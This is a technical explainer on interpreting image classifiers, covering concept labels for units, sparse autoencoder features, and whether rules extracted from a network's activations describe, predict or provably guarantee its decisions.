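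Bau and colleagues also tested unit 150 on ImageNet, which has two airplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane". They counted the unit as active if its highest activation anywhere in the picture exceeded 23.4. This separated the airplane classes from the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. The result is much better than the overlap score because the unit only has to indicate whether a picture contains an airplane, not respond to the airplane's whole outline.

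Even so, an active unit may be weak evidence of an airplane, because balanced accuracy can be high despite many false alarms, as in the ski resort example. Only 100 of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set belong to the two airplane classes. If the unit were active for 80% of these and 8.8% of the others, its balanced accuracy would be 85.6%, but fewer than 2% of the pictures that activate it would belong to an airplane class.

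"Airplane" is the best of the 1,825 available names for unit 150, and airplanes tend to activate the unit, but this does not justify replacing "unit 150 is active" with "there is an airplane" in a rule.

Bau and colleagues found that filters that mattered for many classes matched concepts better than filters that mattered for one class or none. The filters that distinguish one class from the others may therefore be the hardest to name.

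### Describing a unit with a formula

Sometimes no single concept fits a unit because the unit responds to a group of things. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe each unit with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their search starts with single concepts and repeatedly extends the best formulas by one concept, keeping the ten with the highest IoU at each step.

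"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" describes each unit with a logical formula made of concepts, and tests this on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The average IoU, which measures the overlap between the image regions where a unit is active and the regions that match its formula, rose from 0.059 with one concept per unit to 0.099 with up to ten. It could not have fallen, because the search can keep a short formula if no longer one fits better. Even the long formulas leave most of the units' behaviour unexplained.

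The formulas can still correct a misleading name. Network dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula, with an IoU of 0.17, includes pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields. The unit therefore seems to respond to sports grounds in general. But if each of a rule's three units needs a ten-concept formula, the rule involves 30 concepts and is no longer short.

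The search may also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that always finds the formula with the highest IoU among those of the permitted form and length. When concepts could overlap, 10% to 40% of the formulas from the usual search were not the best available.

All of these labels describe only a unit's strongest activations, at the top 0.5% or 1% of positions. A predicate in a rule may have a much lower threshold, so it can be true of many pictures that had no influence on the name. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) addresses this by finding separate formulas for different ranges of activation. In principle, one could name the predicate using the range in which it is true.

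Finding a formula also requires pictures with outlined concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses outlines drawn by a model rather than people and lets the user add concepts to the list. According to *CoSy* (2024), the original method is mainly suited to convolutional units. It can't be applied directly to the features in a transformer's class token, because they have no positions to compare with an outline.

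### How NeSyFOLD and VisionLogic choose names

In NeSyFOLD, Padalkar and colleagues name filters automatically. For each filter in a rule, they take the ten pictures with the strongest response and measure how much of the active region each concept covers. They add up each concept's scores across the pictures, rescale the totals and include in the name every concept within a chosen margin of the highest. If a filter scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, a margin of 0.1 gives the name "cabinets1 door1", where the numbers distinguish filters that share a concept.

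They call this score IoU, but they divide the overlap by the active region instead of the union. In the earlier example, sky would score 60% and airplanes 40%, so the filter would be named "sky". The method therefore favours concepts that fill large parts of many pictures, such as walls in photographs of rooms.

Padalkar and colleagues tested the names on pictures that the rules classified correctly, checking whether the active region showed what the name described. They counted a name as correct if at least one of its concepts was visible. Wider margins gave better results, but largely because they produce longer names, which have more chances to be right.

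The test also leaves out pictures in which the filter is inactive, although NeSyFOLD's rules often depend on inactive filters. For example, a rule for "bathroom" may include the condition "not bed". This means only that the "bed" filter's response is below its threshold, so a picture that meets the condition could still contain a bed.

VisionLogic instead changes the picture to find which part of it a unit depends on. In *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models*, the first version of the VisionLogic paper, Geng, Ye and colleagues (2025) start with a large box that switches the predicate off when filled with random noise. They shrink the box as long as filling it still switches the predicate off, repeat the search several times and keep the smallest box. They then fill everything outside that box with noise and check that the predicate is still true. People then look at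 the boxes from many pictures and decide what they have in common.

This is stronger evidence than overlap because it shows that the region is necessary and sufficient for the predicate in that picture. The name still depends on a person's judgement of what matters in the region, such as its shape, colour or texture. Noise is also not a neutral replacement, since it often activated new predicates when Geng and colleagues used it to make networks misclassify whole pictures.

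The search showed that units and concepts do not match one to one. Unit 489 of ResNet-50, one of the three in the jay rule, often responds to beaks, including those of vultures and kites. Unit 1878 responds to both fox ears and the tops of churches. Unit 170 also responds to fox ears, so several units can respond to the same concept. Some units respond to a whole church or squirrel, and masking any one part of it does not switch them off. These units tended to rank first for their class and to be shared by fewer classes.

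A feature's position can also affect whether a unit responds to it. Unit 170 stayed active when the researchers moved the fox's ears around the picture, but a unit for squirrel tails switched off when they moved the tail. "Squirrel's tail" is therefore too broad a name for the second unit, at least in that picture.

### Units with several meanings

Mu and Andreas described units with formulas of up to ten concepts. They examined 128 of these units by hand and still judged 31% to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things.

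Whether things are unrelated is partly a matter of judgement. Geng and colleagues point out that fox ears and church tops are both triangular, so unit 1878 may simply respond to triangles. Mu and Andreas describe a unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three objects have vertical rails, a concept missing from the list, though they seem unrelated at first.

Polysemantic units make rules ambiguous. Suppose a rule assigns a picture to "fox" if two units are active. One responds to pointed ears or church tops, and the other to reddish fur or autumn leaves. If each unit can be active for either reason, four combinations satisfy the rule:

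- pointed ears and reddish fur
- pointed ears and autumn leaves
- a church top and reddish fur
- a church top and autumn leaves

A person who has seen the units active only on foxes would read the rule as "pointed ears and reddish fur imply fox". This describes the foxes well, but it doesn't show that the same rule would classify a church among autumn trees as a fox. If each unit has two meanings, a rule with three units has eight possible combinations of meanings, and a rule with ten has 1,024.

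The rule can still have high fidelity if the misleading combinations are rare or if the network makes the same mistake. One could test the names by replacing each predicate with a person's judgement of whether the named thing is in the picture, then checking how often the rule still gives the network's answer. Fidelity would drop if the names were wrong.

### Scores that miss wrong names

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 common ways of scoring a unit's name can detect a wrong name. They illustrate the problem with a unit that responds only to pets. Given six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the unit is active for the dogs and the cat.

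| Proposed name | Share of active pictures that fit the name (recall) | Share of pictures fitting the name that are active (precision) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "pet" the same score as "animal", which is too broad, and precision gives it the same score as "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. Only IoU gives the right name a higher score than the others.

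They turned this into two general tests. The first randomly removes half of the labels for a unit's correct concept, which makes the concept too narrow. The second adds false labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many labels, which makes the concept too broad. A score passes if it falls noticeably for more than 90% of units in both tests. IoU, the F1 score (which combines recall and precision), correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve all passed. Recall failed the second test because it did not fall for any unit.

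Many of the failures occur because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in 1% of pictures, doubling the number of pictures labelled with it affects only about one label in a hundred, so any score that gives much weight to correctly labelled negatives barely changes. Both forms of balanced accuracy failed for this reason. The form that corresponds to the airplane test can't reliably detect a name that is too narrow, because a unit that responded to both airplanes and kites could do almost as well on that test as one that responded only to airplanes.

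NeSyFOLD's naming score is a form of recall, so it is likely to fail to flag names that are too broad. Showing people only the pictures that most strongly activate a unit has the same weakness, because they never see pictures that fit the name but leave the unit inactive. VisionLogic's masking also uses only pictures in which the predicate is true, so it can show that a unit responds to the beak in those pictures, but not that the unit responds to beaks in general.

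A score can pass the tests and still give a unit the wrong name. Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on units whose meaning they already knew, such as those in a network's final layer. On a scale where 1 means every correct name ranks above every wrong one, correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. Correlation may do better because it uses the strength of each activation, while IoU records only whether the activation passes a threshold.

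### Replacing units with sparse features

Polysemantic units may result from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Each feature is then a direction that involves many units, and each unit contributes to many features. If this is right, it makes more sense to name the directions than the units, and to write rules about the directions.

A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions. It is a small network that turns a layer's activations $x$ into a longer list of features $z$, most of which should be zero, and then reconstructs the activations from them:

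$$z = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the difference between $\hat x$ and $x$, plus a penalty on the size of the features. The penalty discourages using many features at once. The original network does not change, so researchers can suppress a feature, reconstruct the activations without it and pass them through the remaining layers.

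Some of these features are much easier to name than the original units. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) looked for features that capture a broad category covering several classes. In DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, 479 sparse features had a coverage score above 0.99, compared with 6 random directions and none of the original units. But those 479 were only about one in a thousand of the 491,520 sparse features.

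The results also depend on the type of autoencoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) compared several types on DINOv2, using ten ImageNet classes. With one type, SpaDE, a few classes, including "tench" and "French horn", each had a single feature that identified them perfectly. The F1 score used to measure this is one of the scores that passed the sanity checks. But the ten classes look very different from one another, and a feature that separates a tench from a French horn may not separate a tench from other fish.

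Sparse features can also be misnamed. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that people usually name a feature by looking at the image patches where it is most active, which works only if the feature depends on what is in those patches. In a transformer, attention mixes information between patches, so whatever activates the feature may be elsewhere in the image.

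It is less clear whether a class depends on fewer sparse features than original units. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) measured accuracy as features were removed. Removing the features most active for each class lowered accuracy severely, while removing random ones had little effect until many were gone. Even with no features removed, reconstructing the activations from the features lowered accuracy from 68.25% to 64.82%, so rules over sparse features would describe a slightly different classifier.

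*Line of Sight* (2025) gives a rough idea of how many features a class might need. It examines directions in the activations of an image-and-text model that steer the model's answer from one ImageNet class towards another. Fewer than 100 sparse features approximated such a direction well, and approximations with only 20 steered the model about as effectively as the original direction. This is a small fraction of the available features but still a long list for a rule. These results show that the features can change the model's answer, but they don't establish that the model normally relies on only those features.

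The most direct test on an image classifier is a small study, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026). The classifier, a ConvNeXt, distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the classifier's last layer of maps and chose eight features that seemed to have clear meanings, such as landing gear or fuselage windows. Even these were imprecise, and the landing gear features sometimes responded to engines or other nearby parts.

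For each feature, Sharma took the 50 patches that activated it most and tried two interventions.

| Intervention | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Blurring the patch and its neighbours | 22.0% |
| Blurring a random area of the same size | 4.5% |
| Suppressing the feature at every position | 0% |

The features therefore point to parts of the picture that matter, but the classifier does not depend on any single feature. The 50 patches that activated one feature most strongly all came from Boeing 747s, yet suppressing that feature never changed the answer. Other features probably carry much of the same evidence. The autoencoder may also have been only weakly sparse, since it reconstructed the activations almost perfectly. Each feature would then carry little of the signal.

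Sharma suppressed features only one at a time, so a group of them may still be necessary for a class. One could test whether sparse features give shorter explanations by ranking the features and the original units by their effect on a class, then comparing how many of each are needed to preserve the classifier's decisions on new pictures, including pictures of similar classes.

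## Does a rule that predicts the network describe how it works?

Suppose someone has named the units correctly and extracted the rule "if unit 1's activation exceeds 2, the answer is heron". This rule can be read in three ways. It may only summarize past answers, meaning that it has matched the network's output on the pictures tried so far. It may guarantee that the network will output "heron" for every picture that meets the condition. Or it may describe the mechanism, meaning that the network reaches its answer by checking whether unit 1's activation exceeds 2, or by doing something equivalent.

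A rule offered as a summary of the network's behavior only needs fidelity, meaning that it matches the network's predictions on new pictures of the same kind. A rule offered as a guarantee needs a proof that covers every possible input, or every input in a stated range. A rule offered as a description of the mechanism needs experiments that change units inside the network. Most papers on rule extraction report only fidelity, and even that can be modest, as with VisionLogic's 62% to 72%.

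A rule whose predictions are always correct may still not describe how the network works. The two-class heron network outputs "heron" when $z_1 > 1.6\,z_3 + 0.4\,z_4$, so it always outputs "heron" when unit 1 exceeds 2 and units 3 and 4 are both at most 1. This rule has no exceptions, but the network has no thresholds at those values, and it also outputs "heron" for many pictures that do not meet the rule's conditions.

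### Two rules with perfect fidelity

Two different rules can also match the same network perfectly on a test set. Unit 4's activation is 0.5 for every picture in the table, so the network outputs "heron" when unit 1 exceeds 1.6 times unit 3 plus 0.2.

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 3 | Network | Rule A: heron if unit 1 exceeds 2 | Rule B: heron if unit 3 is below 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 3 | 1 | heron | heron | heron |
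| Test 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | heron | heron | heron |
| Test 3 | 1 | 2 | goose | goose | goose |
| Test 4 | 1.5 | 3 | goose | goose | goose |
| New 1 | 3 | 2 | goose | heron | goose |
| New 2 | 4 | 2 | heron | heron | goose |

Both rules have 100% fidelity on the four test pictures because, in all four, unit 1 is high exactly when unit 3 is low. More test pictures with this pattern would not distinguish the rules. On the first new picture, only rule B matches the network, and on the second, only rule A does.

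Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that no finite set of rules of the usual kinds, however large, can fully determine the numerical outputs of a ReLU network unless those outputs are constant. These include thresholds on single inputs, thresholds on weighted sums, and conditions of the form "at least three of these five statements are true".

The proof starts with a small region of inputs where the output varies steadily and each rule's condition either holds everywhere or fails everywhere. Wurm then builds a second network that gives some inputs in this region the outputs that the first network gave to their neighbours. The rules allow all of those outputs throughout the region, so the second network satisfies every rule but computes a different function.

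This result applies to numerical outputs such as logits. A finite set of rules can determine the class exactly, as the single inequality does for the heron network. Even then, the rules would not describe how the network spreads the computation over its units, as the example of the duplicate units showed.

### Rules that a verifier can prove

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that learns rules from a network's activations and then tries to prove them. The tool trains a decision tree to predict the network's answer from the activations in one layer, recorded either as numbers or as on/off values. It keeps a path through the tree as a rule only if all the training pictures that follow that path had the same outcome.

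For each class, the tool picks the rule that covers the most training pictures and passes it to Marabou, a program that can determine whether a network has any input with specified properties. To prove a rule for the digit 5, Marabou searches for an input that meets the rule's conditions but gives another digit a higher logit than 5. It runs one search for each of the nine other digits. Marabou proves the rule if it shows in all nine searches that no such input exists. It may instead find a counterexample or run out of time.

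Gopinath and colleagues' proof applies only to inputs for which every pixel, and every activation in the chosen layer, stays between the lowest and highest values found in the training pictures that the rule covers. A new picture can meet the rule's conditions and still fall outside this range, for example because one pixel is brighter than in any of those training pictures.

If the proof fails, the tool narrows the range. It first fixes the layer's activations to those of a single training picture, and then fixes the pixels too. The last attempt always succeeds because it covers only one picture, and the network's answer for that picture is already known. A report that the tool "proved" a rule therefore means little unless it also states the range the proof covers.

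The paper gives two examples from a small network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

| Digit | Conditions in the rule | Training pictures covered | Test precision | Test recall | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 917 | 94.7% | 18.4% | Against six of the nine other digits |
| 5 | 12 | 4,332 | 100% | 78.2% | Against all nine, in 15 seconds |

Precision here is the share that the network correctly recognises as that digit among pictures that meet the conditions. Recall is the share of the digit's correctly recognised pictures that meet the conditions. Marabou timed out on the remaining three digits for the first rule.

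The rule for 5 is less informative than its figures suggest, because it mostly restates that the highest logit wins. It uses the network's last layer, which has ten neurons, apparently one logit per digit. The rule requires the neuron for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and puts an upper limit on each of the other nine. Eight of those limits are below 2,202.6, so the thresholds alone guarantee that the neuron for 5 exceeds those eight neurons. The rule for 2 is more informative about the computation because it uses the previous layer, which has 32 neurons, but it covers less than a fifth of the pictures and has no complete proof.

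Gopinath and colleagues also applied the tool to CLIP, which matches pictures with captions as OpenCLIP does, to find out when it correctly distinguishes cars from trucks. One rule had six conditions, chosen from 263,168 activations, and CLIP was right on all 277 training pictures that met them. On test pictures that met them, CLIP was right 67% of the time. The percentages in the paper imply that the test set had 100 pictures that CLIP classified correctly and 49 that it didn't, so CLIP was also right on 67% of the test pictures overall. The rule therefore didn't help predict whether CLIP would be right on a new picture. With so many activations and only about 350 training pictures, some combination of thresholds was almost bound to fit by chance. The test results do not support the paper's claim that these rules show potential.

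### Activation patterns that guarantee a digit

Before VisionLogic, Chuqin Geng worked on guarantees that are not limited to a range around the training pictures. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) describe a class by an activation pattern, a list of neurons that must be on and neurons that must be off. They chose the neurons much as NeuroLogic later did, but for MNIST they required each neuron to be in the same state in at least 99% of a digit's training pictures.

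Geng and colleagues used Marabou to prove that their network, which had four layers of 256 neurons, answers "1" for every possible input that follows the pattern for 1, including unrecognizable images. Of the 1,135 test pictures of a 1, 959 (84%) follow the pattern. The more common kind of guarantee covers only slight changes to individual training pictures, and they found that it covered none of the test pictures.

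The 99% requirement is a compromise. A pattern that lists only neurons that behave the same way in all training pictures of a 1 has fewer conditions, and 99% of test pictures of a 1 follow it. But eight pictures of other digits also follow it, and the guarantee no longer holds for every input.

A proof of this kind also shows only what the network will answer, and that answer may be wrong. One test picture labelled 7 follows the pattern for 1, so the network is guaranteed to call it a 1.

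These patterns are much too long to read. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten them by removing one neuron at a time and running Marabou again after each removal. If the guarantee still held, they left that neuron out.

| Digit | Neurons in the full pattern | Test pictures covered | Neurons in the shortened pattern | Test pictures covered |
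|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 71.5% | 480 | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 70.1% | 491 | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 75.2% | 506 | 97.5% |

(The coverage of the full pattern for 1 is lower than the 84% in the earlier paper, although the network and the 99% requirement appear to be the same.)

Coverage rises because an input has fewer conditions to meet. The shortened pattern for 0 comes close to defining what this network treats as a zero, and every input that matches it is proven to be classified as 0. However, finding it took 751 runs of Marabou. A faster version based on sampling needed 33 runs, but left 532 neurons in the pattern and covered 93.0% of the test pictures.

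A rule with 480 conditions, on almost half of the network's 1,024 neurons, is still far from readable. The shortest possible rule may have fewer conditions, because Geng and colleagues kept a neuron whenever Marabou failed to finish within five minutes. But a rule guaranteed to hold for all inputs probably has to be long, since it must exclude inputs that no pen or camera would produce. Methods such as NeSyFOLD extract shorter rules, which only have to work on ordinary pictures.

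Neither paper proves a rule for a whole class of photographs. In the 2022 paper, the CIFAR-10 experiments used a small convolutional network and covered only the surroundings of seven pictures. The researchers tried to rule out one wrong class for each picture, and succeeded for at most three of the seven with the widest surroundings they tested. In the 2024 paper, they estimated patterns for five ImageNet classes over 8,192 neurons of a VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, but could not verify them because the network is too large for current tools.

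### How hard is it to check every input?

Wurm also shows that checking whether a rule holds for every input of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, which helps explain why verification is so slow.

A false rule can always be disproved briefly, by stating which ReLU units are active for some counterexample and which of the rule's conditions that input meets. Once every unit is fixed as active or inactive, the network's arithmetic is linear, so a computer can quickly confirm that such an input exists. No similarly short proof is known that works for true rules in general. A verifier may have to check every combination of active and inactive units for a counterexample. Thirty units have about a billion combinations, and each additional unit doubles the number.

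"Complete" means that checking rules is as hard as any problem of this type. Wurm shows this by translating each logic puzzle of a certain kind into a network whose output reaches 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. Proving the rule "the output is always below 1" is then the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution. A method that checked all rules quickly would also solve all such puzzles quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

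Simpler rules do not avoid the problem, because thresholds on single inputs belong to the same difficulty class as weighted sums. Checking whether a set of rules is consistent, or whether it determines the output for every input, is at least as hard.

These results describe the worst case, and a particular rule can still be easy to prove, as the rule for the digit 5 was. But they do mean that a verifier that works on small classifiers may not work reliably on large ones. Researchers may have to settle for guarantees over a narrower range of inputs, or for rules about only the last few layers.

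### What on and off leave out

The information that thresholds discard matters most for claims about the mechanism. In a ReLU network, zero is a more natural threshold than most because that is where a unit starts or stops passing on a signal.

Knowing which of the four units are on is not enough to determine the network's answer. All four are on in both the original heron photograph and the goose photograph used to test circuits, so a rule based only on which units are on cannot distinguish the photographs, although the network does so easily.

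Geng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their patterns, which treat all positive activations as the same state. They note that a neuron's activation range can differ between classes, and suggest using more than two states. More states would preserve more of the mechanism but complicate the rules.

### Switching one condition at a time

The most direct way to test a rule as a mechanism is to change one of its conditions inside the network and see whether the network's answer changes as the rule predicts. In the first test picture, unit 1 is at 3 and unit 3 is at 1. If we lower unit 1 to 1, the network's answer changes from "heron" to "goose". Rule A predicts this change, but rule B still gives "heron". If we instead leave unit 1 at 3 and raise unit 3 to 2, the network again answers "goose", which rule B predicts and rule A does not. Neither rule therefore describes how the network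 works, although both had perfect fidelity.

A thorough test has to change the units the rule leaves out as well as those it mentions. If a rule requires two units to be active, the experimenter should also test all four combinations of those units being on or off, as when measuring an interaction.

The size of the change matters too. Lowering unit 1 from 2.1 to 1.9 makes rule A's condition false but changes the margin by only 0.1, which will rarely affect the answer. Setting the unit to zero changes the margin by about ten times as much, and could make the network appear to have a threshold at 2 when it is only responding to a large change. A reasonable compromise is to replace the activation with several different values taken from real pictures in which the condition is false.

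The experiments described earlier cover only parts of this test. Bau and colleagues removed filters but had no logical rule to compare the effects with. Hada and colleagues used masks that changed many activations at once. In VisionLogic, Geng and colleagues masked regions of the picture, which tests the link from the picture to the predicate but not from the predicate to the class. None of these experiments switched the conditions of an if-then rule one at a time and compared the network's answers with the rule's.

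### When the pictures change

Altered pictures are another way to test a rule, because they can break the usual relationships between units. Adversarial attacks break them with changes too small for a person to notice.

Bau and colleagues attacked a photograph of a ski resort until their scene classifier called it a bedroom. They then looked at the four filters most important to each class. Activations fell in the filters for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in filters for beds, heads and sofas where the picture showed none of these. Across 1,000 attacked pictures, the filters important to the original class and to the wrong one changed most.

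This is good evidence that the important filters matter even on pictures unlike those used to find them. They may not account for the whole error, though, because an attack also changes many other filters, and many small changes can add up. One could test this by restoring only the important filters to their original activations and checking whether the network again classifies the picture as a ski resort.

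In VisionLogic, Geng and colleagues altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures so that the network misclassified each one. They attributed each failure either to the picture losing predicates that support its true class or to it gaining predicates that support another class. The table shows how many failures they attributed to lost predicates.

| Alteration | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Base | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
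| Random noise | 79 | 116 | 149 | 109 |
| Pixelation | 214 | 329 | 267 | 298 |
| Adversarial attack | 377 | 561 | 653 | 612 |

Noise and pixelation mostly caused failures by adding predicates, so a network can misclassify a picture even when all the evidence for the correct class is still present. Adversarial attacks also mostly added predicates in ResNet-50, but more often removed them in the other three networks, which use more predicates per picture.

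For example, after the researchers added random noise to the jay photograph, all three predicates in its rule were still true, but many others had become true as well, and the network classified the image as a badger. The rule therefore does not guarantee that the network will answer "jay". A rule that was always correct would also need conditions that exclude badgers and every other rival class, which is one reason proven rules are so long.

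The counts are less certain. Geng and colleagues seem to have judged the causes by how the predicates affected VisionLogic's own class scores, not by restoring or removing them in the network. Since those scores often disagree with the network, some failures may have a different cause. The two counts also always add up to 1,000, although either change alone might be enough to cause a failure, or both might be needed.

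Verified patterns could help to detect altered pictures. When Geng and colleagues attacked ImageNet pictures that followed the VGG-19 patterns they had estimated, none of the misclassified versions still followed the pattern of the original class. But each pattern covers on average only about 40% of its class's training pictures, so a detector that required pictures to follow the pattern would also reject most ordinary ones. The attacks were designed to fool the classifier, and an attacker who knew about the patterns might be able to fool it with pictures that still follow them.

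### Networks that are formulas

Another approach is to build a network out of logical operations, so that the rule and the mechanism are the same. In a differentiable logic gate network, training determines which simple gate, such as AND or OR, each unit becomes. The finished network is a logical formula. But the formula has an operation for every gate, so a network with many thousands of gates would still be very hard to understand.

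Łukasiewicz networks use a logic in which statements can be partly true, with values between 0 and 1. The basic operations are

$$x \text{ AND } y = \max(0,\; x+y-1), \qquad x \text{ OR } y = \min(1,\; x+y), \qquad \text{NOT } x = 1-x$$

If one statement has a value of 0.8 and another 0.7, their AND is 0.5 and their OR is 1. A neuron can compute AND exactly by adding its two inputs, subtracting 1 and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. The formula therefore keeps the graded values that an ordinary threshold discards.

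Neurons can be read exactly as logical operations only if the network's weights are −1, 0 or 1 and each neuron's constant has the right whole-number value. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) compares three ways of pushing weights to these values during training. It also proves that deeper networks can include connections that carry a layer's input around that layer. The neurons that combine this input with the layer's output still compute an exact AND or OR, provided that their constants are −1 or 0. Other neurons can end up with combinations of weights that match no single operation. The extracted formula can then only approximate those neurons, so it no longer describes the network exactly.

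Leandro tested the method on six tabular datasets, each with two classes and at most 111 input features. He did not test it on images, so its accuracy on them has not been shown. He leaves tasks with more than two classes to future work.

Even on small tables, Leandro counted only one formula in the main experiments that needed no approximation. It came from an artificial puzzle called MONK-3 and used two features, body shape and jacket colour. Its accuracy was 97.2%. All ten training runs ended with whole-number weights, but their average accuracy was 71.4%, so a network that is easy to translate into logic may still be a poor classifier.
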